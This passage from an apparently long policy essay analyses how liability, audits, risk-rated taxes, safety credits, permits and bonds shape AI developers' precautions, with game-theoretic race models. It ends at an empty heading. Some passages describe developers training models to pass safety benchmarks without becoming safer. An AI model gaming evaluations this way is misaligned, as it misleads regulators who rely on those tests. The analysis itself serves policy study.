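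In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that set up a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The laws don't yet subject any model to an audit, and the registry doesn't have to be fully running until January 1, 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Lawmakers elsewhere have proposed giving companies that pass such checks protection from lawsuits, which would make the auditor's independence even more important.

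## Taxes: putting a price on risky activity

An auditor can penalize a developer only for breaking a rule. If the law requires standard precautions, a developer that takes them passes its audit and pays nothing for the $100 million of expected harm that remains. A tax can make the developer pay for that harm too.

A Pigouvian tax, named after Arthur Pigou, equals the harm that an activity is expected to cause to others. For example, a factory owner would pay a tax on each ton of smoke roughly equal to the harm it does to the neighbors. The owner could then fit a filter, burn cleaner coal, make fewer goods or pay the tax, and the state would not need to know which option was cheapest.

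### Three taxes on the same release

The table shows what the developer in the release example would pay for precautions and tax together if it faced no liability. The first tax is a flat $100 million per release. The second is risk-rated, meaning it falls when the developer takes measurable precautions, and it equals the expected harm at each level of precaution. The third is the risk-rated tax when the regulator can't tell standard precautions from thorough ones and charges the average, $70 million, for both.

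| Precautions | Flat tax | Risk-rated tax | Risk-rated tax with poor measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Standard | $120 million | $120 million | $90 million |
| Thorough | $150 million | $90 million | $120 million |
| **Cheapest choice** | None | Thorough | Standard |

The flat tax affects whether the developer releases the model but not how carefully it does so. Precautions cost money and don't reduce the tax, so the developer skips them. The tax stops the minor release, which would earn only $70 million and should not go ahead. But it also stops a release that would earn $95 million, which would be worth doing with thorough precautions. And it allows a release that would earn $150 million, even though the developer will take no precautions and cause $200 million of expected harm.

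The risk-rated tax costs the developer the same amount as strict liability would if every victim were compensated. The developer takes thorough precautions and drops the minor release.

With poor measurement, thorough precautions cost an extra $30 million and save no tax, so the developer takes only standard precautions. The $70 million charge is then too low, because everyone who pays it is causing $100 million of expected harm. Raising the charge to $100 million would make the tax match the harm, but it would still give developers no incentive to take thorough precautions.

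### What to tax

In their 2026 survey of the main options for taxing AI, Faivre and Cen say that a corrective tax needs a base (the thing taxed) that officials can verify, that tracks the harm, and that the taxpayer can still reduce. The bases that are easiest for officials to measure do not track accident risk very well.

| Tax base | Can officials measure it? | Do thorough precautions lower the bill? | Main gap |
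|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Yes, from data center records | No | Says little about how safe the model is |
| Tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes | Yes, from billing records | No | Misses training |
| Revenue | Yes, from company accounts | No | Misses models that developers give away |
| Releases | Yes, once the law defines a release | No | Misses models used only inside the company |
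| Measured risk | Only roughly | Yes | Depends on tests that developers may game |

Computing power has some connection to danger, since the most capable models usually take the most computing to train. A tax on it could therefore discourage risky projects. But in the release example, the same model is five times as likely to cause an accident without precautions as with thorough ones, and it may take the same computing power to train either way. Safety testing also uses computing power. If $20 million of the $50 million for thorough precautions went on computing, a 10% tax would make those precautions $2 million more expensive. (Once developers are racing each other, a higher price for computing can have other effects on safety spending.)

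A revenue tax would miss open-weight models that developers give away for free, although liability is also particularly hard to apply to those models. A tax per release would encourage developers to combine several updates into one release.

A regulator could make a tax on something easy to measure more precise by giving credits for meeting safety benchmarks, but Faivre and Cen warn that companies might pass the tests without reducing the risk much. Suppose the regulator charges $200 million per release and takes off $160 million if the model passes a hacking benchmark. An honest developer spends $50 million on thorough precautions and pays $40 million in tax, for a total of $90 million. A developer that spends $10 million training its model to pass the benchmark, without making it any safer, pays the same tax, for a total of $50 million.

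### Who pays, and how much

A tax works best when it falls on whoever can reduce the risk, which in the release example is the developer. A tax on the data center's electricity would raise the price the developer pays for computing, but that price would be the same whether or not the developer monitored accounts for misuse.

Where the tax falls also matters if the harm can't be undone. A charge each time someone uses a model could discourage wasteful use, but it would come too late to prevent harm from a dangerous model that anyone can already download. Faivre and Cen favor charging the developer directly in such cases.

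The company that pays a tax may not bear its cost. A developer could recover a $40 million tax from two million subscribers by charging each $20 more. This is partly how a Pigouvian tax is supposed to work, because higher prices reduce demand for a risky product. But the cost could also fall on small businesses or poorer users who have no influence over the developer's precautions.

The regulator doesn't need to know the exact risk to set a useful rate. In the release example, suppose the regulator's estimates are wrong by the same factor at all three levels of precaution. Thorough precautions remain the developer's cheapest choice unless the estimates are less than half the true risk. If they are less than a fifth of it, the developer takes no precautions. Estimates that are too high never make the developer less careful, but they can stop good releases. The developer would cancel its $300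 million release if the estimates were more than about six times the true risk.

These margins are wider than most taxes allow, but people who study AI risk often disagree by more than a factor of ten. The regulator also has to get the differences between the levels right, because they create the financial incentive to take precautions.

### What taxes do better than damages

A tax can make developers pay for expected harm even when victims don't sue or can't prove which model was used. If an attack cost two million small businesses $5,000 each, few of them would sue, but the developer would already have paid for the expected harm when it released the model. It would also have paid if the criminals left no trace of which model they used.

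The developer also pays the tax while it still has money. A developer with $1 billion takes no precautions under strict liability, but it could easily pay a tax of $40 million or even $200 million, so a risk-rated tax would make it take thorough precautions.

A developer's optimism also matters less under a tax, because a developer that thinks the regulator exaggerates the risk still has to pay the official rate. However, Guerreiro and colleagues show that differences in belief can keep even well-set taxes from producing the best outcome.

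Faivre and Cen also argue that governments could introduce an AI tax quickly, since they already have tax offices and companies already have accountants. This argument is good for a tax on revenue or electricity but much less persuasive for a tax on measured risk, because tax inspectors can check a company's sales but not whether its model will help someone hack a hospital.

The revenue could help pay for people who can. For the 2026 financial year, Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. The tax on one thorough release in the example would raise four times as much. Tobacco companies already pay fees that support their regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. The law would have to reserve the money for oversight, or Congress could spend it on something else.

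The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* points out that an AI tax can't both sharply reduce AI use and raise a lot of money. Risk-rated taxes have a milder version of this problem. If the developer in the example responds as intended, revenue falls from $200 million to $40 million. The drop would reflect lower risk, but an oversight agency would still need a steady budget, so a fixed fee is a better way to fund it.

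### Does AI risk suit a tax?

Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages for near misses, once campaigned for a carbon tax. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he explains why he prefers liability for AI. A tax suits carbon because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and governments can count the tons. Lawsuits would work poorly, since someone whose house floods can't show whose emissions caused the flood and would have to sue almost the whole world.

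Weil thinks AI poses the opposite problem from carbon emissions. A particular system will usually cause the harm, so the victim will know whom to sue. But AI risk has no unit to tax like the ton of carbon dioxide, because two models of the same size can carry very different risks. Weil would prefer a "misalignment tax" that falls only on unsafe systems, and he thinks liability would work like one.

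This argument is convincing against taxing computing power to reduce accidents, but less so against a risk-rated tax. First, AI harms may be harder to trace than Weil suggests, as with the stolen bank password, and a developer that expects to pay in only 40% of accidents has no reason to go beyond standard precautions.

Weil also says that nobody can assess how risky a system is before its release. But his plan would make developers buy insurance before deployment, and an insurer has to make the same assessment to set a fair premium. Like a tax, insurance will reward thorough precautions only if insurers can tell them from standard ones, and in that case a tax office could hire the same experts or base its charge on the premium. One advantage of insurers over a tax office is that they lose their own money if they underestimate the risk.

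Weil adds that a government that could measure risk perfectly might simply decide which releases to allow, though he accepts that uncertainty about their benefits could still justify a tax. A regulator might know that a release would carry $40 million of expected harm even with thorough precautions, but not whether the release is worth $300 million or $70 million. A tax lets the regulator leave that judgment to the developer.

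Weil's best point is that a tax needs an estimate of the risk before anyone has seen the system fail. That estimate is hardest to make for catastrophes, which Faivre and Cen consider "inherently speculative" because there is so little evidence about their probability. A risk-rated tax therefore looks more promising for harms such as cyberattacks, where tests and past incidents provide some evidence, than for a loss of human control over AI.

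### Sweden's charge on measured pollution

Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides, which cause smog and acid rain, shows that a charge can work well when the harm is measurable. Since 1992, large power and heating plants have paid for every kilogram they emit. The charge began at 40 kronor per kilogram, about $7 at the time, and rose to 50 kronor in 2008.

Most plants measure their emissions continuously. Those that don't must pay as though they emitted more than a typical plant, which gives them a reason to install a meter. The government keeps less than 1% of the money for administration and returns the rest to the plants in proportion to the energy they produce, so plants that pollute less than average per unit of energy profit from the scheme and dirtier ones lose money.

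Without the refund, large plants would have been at a disadvantage against small ones that paid nothing, as Thomas Sterner and Lena Höglund Isaksson explain in *Refunded Emission Payments Theory* (2006). The charge at first applied only to plants producing at least 50 gigawatt-hours a year, because monitoring was too expensive for smaller ones. The refund also made a high charge more acceptable to the industry.

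According to the OECD's *Taxation, Innovation and the Environment* (2010), 7% of the plants had equipment or methods for reducing these emissions in 1992, and 62% did a year later. By the late 2000s, the plants emitted about half as much per unit of energy as in 1992. The charge probably wasn't the only cause, because many plants also had to meet emission limits in their permits. But the sudden change in the first year is hard to explain without the charge.

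AI regulators could copy the rule about missing meters. A developer that refused to let evaluators measure its precautions would pay the $200 million rate for taking none. The developer would have to show that it deserved a lower rate, and the regulator would not have to prove carelessness.

The refund would be harder to copy, because it could remove the incentive to take thorough precautions in an industry with very few companies. Suppose five developers each make a release like the one in the example, pay the risk-rated tax and share the revenue equally. A developer that moves from standard to thorough precautions spends $30 million more on precautions, pays $60 million less tax and receives $12 million less in refunds, so it comes out $18 million ahead. With only two developers, its refund would fall by $30 million and it would just break even.

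Refunds also encourage too many releases. If everyone takes thorough precautions, each developer pays $40 million and gets it back. The developer of the minor release would then earn $20 million after precautions and go ahead, even though the release costs society more than it is worth.

A more basic difference is that a chimney emits pollution continuously and a meter can record it, while an AI release may cause no harm for years and then cause $10 billion of it in a week. Unlike Sweden's charge on pollution that has already happened, a tax on AI risk would charge for an accident that probably won't happen.

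### Relocation and innovation

A developer might avoid a tax by moving. A tax on data centers encourages companies to build them elsewhere, possibly in a country with weaker safety rules. A tax on AI services sold to domestic customers is harder to escape, because it can apply wherever the developer trained or runs the model. But it wouldn't cover a model sold only abroad, which a criminal could still use to attack a domestic hospital.

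A tax that gives developers the right incentive to take precautions can still be large enough to make them move abroad. If moving costs $25 million and avoids a $40 million tax, the developer saves $15 million, and it might then take no precautions at all. A Swedish-style refund would greatly reduce this problem, since the average developer would get back what it paid.

The Tax Foundation and the Cato Institute warn that new burdens on American data centers would push investment overseas, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Cato's Scott Lincicome would start by removing the subsidies that data centers already receive, and he predicts that companies would still build the data centers. This would be a sensible first step even for people who want an AI tax, because there is little point in taxing an activity while subsidizing it.

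Taxing computing power can also be an inefficient way to raise money. Cato Institute (2026) argues that businesses use AI to make other things, so a tax on chips and data centers adds to costs at each stage of production, and products that pass through more stages carry more hidden tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, similarly distinguish final AI services from productive investments when deciding what to tax. These are good reasons not to tax computing power just for revenue, but they don't apply in the same way to a risk-rated tax, because an accident harms outsiders whether the customer is a business or a household.

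ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026) recommends that governments raise revenue from broad taxes instead of singling out AI. A Pigouvian tax does single out an activity, but it stops only releases that cost more than they earn. It can still stop too many, because a tax equal to expected harm, like strict liability, doesn't account for benefits to people who never pay for the model. The government could lower the tax rate for releases with large public benefits, which is an advantage over strict liability.

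### Credits for safety work

Tax law could reward precautions as well as charge for risk. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI companies spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on capabilities for every dollar they spend on safety. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel worry that ordinary regulation looks like a handicap for American companies in a race with China. Tax incentives could instead "make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable".

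They propose a tax credit for safety research, incentives for consumers to buy secure AI products, and penalties that take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, compares the consumer incentive to tax breaks for energy-efficient products. The penalties would grow with the seriousness of the problem and could include a tax surcharge.

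A tax credit would have to be large to change a developer's release decision. Even if an accident would cost the developer $1 billion in lost customers and reputation, the credit would need to cover more than half the cost of precautions to make standard ones worthwhile, and more than 80% to make thorough ones worthwhile. By comparison, the ordinary federal research credit covers at most 20% of a company's additional research spending.

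Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. For now, a surcharge on their income tax would raise nothing, and a credit against it would be worth nothing to them unless the government paid it in cash.

Credits make more sense for research that helps everyone. In a blog post for LawAI, a legal research group, Weil describes alignment and safety research as a public good, which liability can't provide on its own. If one developer publishes a better way to detect hacking, its rivals can use it for free. The developer will probably invest too little in such work even if it pays for every accident it causes, so subsidizing the research would help.

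The government would still have to decide what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably might prevent accidents, but it also improves the product, and the developer would have done it anyway. Arbel suggests that the Internal Revenue Service could draw on its experience with research credits, require detailed documents and use industry benchmarks to catch "safety-washing", in which a company presents ordinary work as safety research.

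ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) proposes a tax credit that would require companies to publish a safety policy with risk assessments, security protocols and incident response plans. The credit would expire after ten years so that Congress could review it. The policy requirement is easy to check, but a company could write an impressive document and still take only standard precautions. Paying for specific results, such as a safeguard that other developers can use, would be harder to exploit.

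### Tradable permits and deposits

A government could also limit the total amount of a risky activity and let companies trade permits for it, instead of setting a price on it. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose such a system for the computations that companies use to run AI models. They want to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete, not to prevent accidents.

Two common ways to give companies free permits are "grandfathering" and "benchmarking". Under grandfathering, each company gets permits covering a fixed share of its past use. Under benchmarking, the number of permits depends on how much the company produces and how efficiently the regulator thinks it should produce. Companies that need fewer permits than they receive can sell the rest. Giving permits away reduces the incentive to relocate, because companies pay only for what they use beyond their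 allowance.

A permit system might cap expected harm from accidents at $200 million a year. In the example, that would cover five releases with thorough precautions or one with none. The five would earn a total of $1.25 billion after paying for precautions, compared with $300 million for the one, so careful developers could outbid a careless one for the permits.

But regulators would still have to measure how much risk each release used up, which is also the difficulty with a risk-rated tax. Limiting computing power would be easier, but it would not make developers take precautions with the computing power they had. The choice between fixing a price and fixing a quantity also depends on whether setting the wrong price or the wrong quantity would do more damage.

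Bornstein and Bedi mention another option, in which a developer pays a deposit and gets it back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set period. Unless the deposit is enormous, this creates a much weaker incentive than a bottle deposit does. A person who throws away a bottle always loses the deposit, but in the release example, a developer that takes no precautions loses it only 2% of the time. The developer's deposit would have to exceed $5 billion to make thorough precautions worthwhile.

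### AI tax laws and bills in December 2026

Lawmakers have proposed many AI taxes, but mostly to raise money, help workers or deal with the effects of data centers.

| Tax or proposal | Status | What it would do | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's electricity tax | Approved by state lawmakers in 2026 | Tax data centers' electricity use | Energy and revenue |
| Representative Andrea Salinas's H.R. 10102 | Introduced in August 2026 | Charge one cent per kilowatt-hour at data centers above one megawatt | Communities and the environment |
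| Representative Greg Casar's H.R. 10044 | Introduced in August 2026 | Tax tokens or AI revenue, at rates that rise with unemployment | Jobs |
| Senator Ron Wyden's data center proposal | White paper in August 2026, followed by a push for legislation in October | Tax data centers' receipts and end some of their tax breaks | Displaced workers |
| Senator Mark Warner's S. 5054 | Introduced in July 2026 | Stop AI data centers from deducting some investments immediately | Revenue |
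| Senator Bernie Sanders's S. 4825 | Introduced in June 2026 | Take a one-time 50% tax from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in shares | Public ownership |

None of these measures would charge a developer less for taking precautions against accidents. The tax in Casar's bill would start at 2% of the value of a company's tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever raises more, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). If the release in the example brought in $500 million of revenue, the 3% rate would cost the developer $15 million whatever precautions it took. Under Salinas's bill, a data center drawing a steady 100 megawatts would pay about $8.8 million a year, however safe its models were.

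Some of these taxes could still affect safety by slowing AI's growth, but probably not by much. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson oppose Warner's plan in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, but even they estimate that it would reduce long-run economic growth by less than 0.05%. They expect it to raise $29.9 billion over ten years.

Ramzanali's list shows how little attention legislators and tax experts have paid to accident risk. It has 34 entries, including taxes on chips, data, robotaxis, layoffs and wealth, but none on the risk that a model will cause an accident. Exceptions among academics include Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, and the tax scholar Avi-Yonah, whose *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) suggests using tax incentives to limit copyright infringement and false statements by AI systems.

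Taxes on data centers may have more political support than taxes on risk. Voters considered 47 ballot measures on data centers in 2026, most of which would restrict construction, and took the permissive side in only one (Weidinger 2026, *Will New Taxes on Data Centers Pay for Expanded Benefits?*). Residents mainly worry about electricity bills, water and noise (Edwards 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). A tax on electricity use addresses at least the worry about bills, but it would not help the hospital in the release example.

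Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and the Senate can pass tax bills with a simple majority through budget reconciliation. Most other safety legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a tax could be the easiest kind of AI safety law to get through Congress. President Trump could still veto it, however, and Leddy reports in *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert* that congressional Republicans have been largely quiet about a new AI tax.

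## How competition between developers changes what each instrument achieves

So far, the developer in the release example has had no rivals. Damages equal to the harm, or a tax equal to the expected harm, make such a developer take thorough precautions. A developer with rivals must also consider the customers it could lose while taking those precautions.

Economists study such situations with strategic models, also called games. Each model lists the players, the choices open to them, and each player's payoff from every combination of choices. An equilibrium is a combination in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Companies can get stuck in an equilibrium that they all dislike, because no company would gain by being the only one to change.

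### Two developers in one market

Suppose two developers are each about to release a model like the one in the example, and each takes either thorough precautions or none. If both make the same choice, each earns $300 million before paying for precautions and damages. If only one skips precautions, it releases sooner and takes half of the other's business, so it earns $450 million and the other earns $150 million. Thorough precautions still cost $50 million and reduce the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 0.4%.

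The table shows one developer's expected profit under full liability, meaning strict liability with every victim paid.

| This developer's choice | If the other is thorough | If the other takes no precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | $210 million | $60 million |
| None | $250 million | $100 million |

Each developer earns $40 million more by skipping precautions, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip them and earn $100 million each, although each would earn $210 million if both took them. Expected harm to outsiders is $400 million, compared with $80 million if both took precautions.

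Full liability fails here because a developer that skips precautions also takes business from its rival. The developer pays for the $160 million of expected harm it adds, but it saves $50 million on precautions and gains $150 million of business. Courts don't make companies compensate rivals for customers lost to ordinary competition. In the example, this business only moves from one developer to the other, so society gains nothing from it.

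A developer will take thorough precautions if

Δ*p* × *D* ≥ *c* + *b*

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of an accident (1.6 percentage points), *D* is the damages, *c* is the cost of precautions and *b* is the business that the developer would lose by being careful. With *c* at $50 million and *b* at $150 million, *D* has to be at least $12.5 billion. For a lone developer with the same two choices, *b* is zero and about $3.1 billion would do. Full compensation of $10 billion used to have a wide safety margin, and competition uses up all of it.

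| Instrument | What makes a lone developer thorough | What makes two rivals thorough |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | $10 billion is more than enough | $12.5 billion |
| Fine, if auditors detect 20% of violations | $250 million | $1 billion |
| Blocking the release of a developer that fails its audit | Detection of more than 17% of violations | Detection of more than 44% of violations |
| Risk-rated tax | Equal to expected harm | 1.25 times expected harm |
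| Flat tax | No amount | No amount |

The gain from skipping precautions has risen from $50 million to $200 million, so the fine has to quadruple. A flat tax still can't make a release safer.

Raising damages above the harm can lead developers to cancel releases that are worth more than they cost society. If damages are set at $12.5 billion, a careful release costs the developer $100 million in precautions and expected damages but costs society only $90 million, so a developer would cancel a careful release worth $95 million. A tax can avoid this problem. The regulator could charge $40 million for a careful release and $240 million for a careless one, which keeps the required $200 million gap without overcharging careful developers.

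Negligence does slightly better than strict liability here. If courts require thorough care, a careful developer owes nothing, while one that skips precautions gains $200 million and expects to pay $200 million in damages. The developer is then indifferent, so it will skip precautions if even a few victims go unpaid.

These results depend heavily on *b*. If the fast developer could take only $100 million of business, full liability would still work. In the original example, the developers would gain from tougher law. With damages of $12.5 billion, both are careful and each earns $200 million, twice what it earns when damages only match the harm. A developer could therefore sincerely lobby for a law against something it is doing now.

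### Races to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known race model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much each team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster).

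Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But if there are *n* teams, it was going to win 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now bears an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

with *s* stopping at 1. If *μ* is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams brings it down to zero.

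In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each of the two teams learns its own capability, or both teams' capabilities. A leading team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead. This is a possible objection to audits that publish what each developer's models can do, though not to audits that publish what precautions it took. The objection depends on the teams choosing only once, so that neither can respond to what the other does.

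*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for racing that correspond fairly well to what different laws can change. In the paper, three developers choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Each ignores most of the danger that its own speed creates for the others, and each wants to win a commercial prize. Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

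| What developers take into account | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The prize, and only a third of the danger from their own speed | 75% |
| The prize, and all of that danger | 33% |
| No prize for speed, and only a third of that danger | 12% |
| One common limit on speed, chosen for their joint benefit | 6% |

In Gan's model, making each developer take all the danger into account removes about three-fifths of the gap between racing and the common limit. The rest remains because developers still win customers by moving faster. This change resembles liability only imperfectly, since the danger in the model is to the developers' own future profits and not to outsiders.

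Competition also makes safety requirements less effective. If every developer must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the share it spends on capabilities rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects that the audits in the September 2026 White House accord could reduce risk but would not slow the race, since the accord sets no limit on speed.

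These numbers illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. Gan chose the strength of competition so that developers would spend half their computing power on research, so the model provides no evidence of how hard real developers race. If developers needed less than about 13 months to get through the dangerous period, no strength of competition would make them spend that share on research.

More competitors usually increase the danger. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers and 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that if the market is large enough, companies race even though they expect to be worse off by reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. It also shows that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts spending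 from safety to speed. This is a problem for competition policy, which normally treats more rivals as an improvement.

### Liability, taxes and waiting periods in a race to release

The two-developer example assumes that skipping precautions wins customers. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) derives a similar result from a model in which two companies decide when to release a product. Each company can release immediately and gain a lasting lead in the market, or spend the first period on beta testing. If it releases an unsafe product, it pays for part of the harm and can then withdraw the product.

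The analysis starts with a single company, which should pay for a share of the harm equal to its share of the total benefit (its profit plus the benefit to consumers). If consumers gain a dollar for every dollar of profit, the company should pay for half the harm, and full liability would make it too cautious.

With two companies, even this carefully chosen liability can fail, because each may release too early to get ahead of the other. Choi and colleagues also find that at higher levels of risk both may wait too long, because each can learn whether the technology is safe by watching its rival release first. In that case, raising damages to stop a race would make the delay worse. A legislature would need to know whether companies are likely to release too early or too late, but calls for tougher liability mostly assume a race.

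*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, compares several policies in a similar race. A tax equal to the harm makes companies wait longer but doesn't remove the reward for going first. A minimum quality standard can bring about the best release date, because neither company can gain by releasing below it. But the standard has to be set at the right level, because one set too high delays useful products.

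Qi finds that compulsory waiting periods backfire. Suppose two developers would each release a model in month 12, and a new law makes them wait three months after announcing that a model is finished. Each now announces in month 9 to avoid releasing after the other. The models still come out in month 12, but with three months less work. This result depends on Qi's assumption that developers can't improve a model while it waits. A law could avoid the problem by letting them keep fixing safety faults during the waiting period, provided that auditors test the final version.

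### Changing the price of computing power

A tax on computing power can make competing developers either more careful or less careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning the market, but a disaster hurts everyone.

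Let *X*ₚ be the computing power that a developer spends on performance and *X*ₛ the amount it spends on safety. Its performance *p* and its odds of avoiding a disaster *s* are

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly more computing power improves safety and performance. The important number is *θ*, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a model safe as the model gets more capable.

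If the developers are identical, a higher price for computing makes a disaster less likely only when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a developer uses four times as much computing for each purpose. If *θ* is 2, its odds of avoiding a disaster halve, so a higher price reduces the risk. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds improve by 41%, so a higher price increases the risk. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *θ* for frontier models, which is another reason to doubt that a tax on computing power would prevent accidents.

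How a subsidy for computing power affects safety depends on *θ* and on which developer receives it. When *θ* is high, subsidizing the weaker developer makes the market less safe, because it narrows the gap between rivals and both cut safety work to compete. Subsidizing the stronger developer is better, since a comfortable lead lets it spend more on safety, though at the highest values of *θ* subsidizing nobody is best. When *θ* is low, the result can reverse, because helping the stronger developer pushes the weaker one to cut safety work, and narrowing the gap does less damage.

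A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because nobody else can compete and that developer is free to be careful. Jensen and colleagues note that this fails if the developer values better performance for its own sake. The subsidy would also leave one company in control of the market.

Subsidizing the more safety-conscious developer isn't reliably good either. If that developer is only somewhat more worried than its rival, the subsidy can lead the rival to cut so much safety that the total risk rises. Subsidizing the more safety-conscious developer is clearly better only when the two disagree greatly about how hard safety is and only the winner's model can cause a disaster.

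Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many sets of parameter values, so the patterns have not been proven mathematically. Still, they are a reason for caution about plans such as Bornstein and Bedi's permit scheme, which would help smaller AI companies compete. The subsidies in the model are for computing in general, and a subsidy that developers could spend only on safety would not give them the same opportunity to race.

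### Bonds for a catastrophe that hits everyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that developers' fear of a catastrophe that would ruin them too can have no effect on a race to deploy AGI.

Two players, which could be companies or countries, decide whether to deploy first. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *π* the probability that it is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it and *D* each player's loss in a catastrophe. The follower gets a share *S* of the value.

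Leader's payoff: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower's payoff: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A player deploys once leading pays more than following. The catastrophe term, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both payoffs and cancels, so deployment starts when *V* reaches

*I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*]

In an invented example with two players, deployment costs $10 billion, the AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each player $1 trillion, and the winner takes everything. A player will deploy once the AGI is worth $11 billion. Deployment is worthwhile only above $122 billion if the player counts its own expected loss from a catastrophe, and only above $233 billion if it counts both players' losses. If the catastrophe cost ten times as much, the players would still deploy at $11 billion.

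Tan proposes a bond that the leader posts before deployment, because there may be no court left to collect the money afterwards. Only the leader can lose the bond, so it doesn't cancel out. In the example, a $100 billion bond raises the threshold from $11 billion to $22 billion. Reaching the best threshold, $233 billion, would take a bond of twice *D*, or $2 trillion, which Tan accepts nobody could post.

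This figure may be much too high for the bond that Tan describes. In the text, a leader forfeits the bond if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a catastrophe follows. But in the equation, the leader loses the bond only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, which happens 10% of the time. A certain loss of $200 billion has the same effect as a 10% chance of losing $2 trillion. A reliable certificate could therefore replace most of the collateral, although $200 billion is still an enormous sum.

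Sharing the prize is an alternative to a bond in Tan's model, because a player that expects a good share has less to fear from coming second. In the example, the follower would need about 48% of the value. Armstrong and colleagues would describe this as reducing enmity.

The cancellation depends on a strong assumption in Tan's payoffs, that a player that holds back faces exactly the same risk from its rival's deployment as it would have created itself, so waiting never makes the world safer. In the two-developer example, by contrast, each careful release removes $160 million of expected harm whatever the other developer does. Tan also discusses a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players can settle on mutual restraint if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes players deciding whether to start a race, not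 players already in one.

Tan's more worrying point is that good intentions can also drive a race. Suppose a developer believes its AGI has a 92% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 90% chance. With $1 trillion at stake, it values going first at an extra $20 billion, which is more than the cost of deployment. It would race even if the AGI earned nothing, and it would race harder the more it feared a catastrophe. If each developer thinks it is the more careful one, both will race.

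### Reputation and customers

Real developers have other reasons to be careful that the two-developer example leaves out, such as protecting their reputation. Losing customers and confidence after an accident acts like extra damages. Under full liability, this loss would have to add another $2.5 billion to the developer's costs to make both developers careful, so the $1 billion loss assumed earlier would not be enough.

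Customers could also reward care before any accident. If enough of them preferred the safer model, the careful developer would lose less business, and full liability would work once that loss fell to $110 million. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drug companies compete fiercely but rarely race to cut safety, partly because doctors and patients strongly prefer medicines proven safe and partly because regulators require extensive testing before sale. AI customers have more trouble judging safety, so they may choose on features and performance instead.

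Demand for safety probably varies by product. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people won't buy unless they are both capable and safe. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, argues that how AI companies try to make money could raise or lower their customers' demand for safety and security. Tsoy finds that business customers will pay for a safer model, which is encouraging, but assumes a single developer, so those customers can't switch to a faster rival. Customer demand for safety also doesn't help the hospital in the release example, because it never bought the model.

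### Developers that meet again

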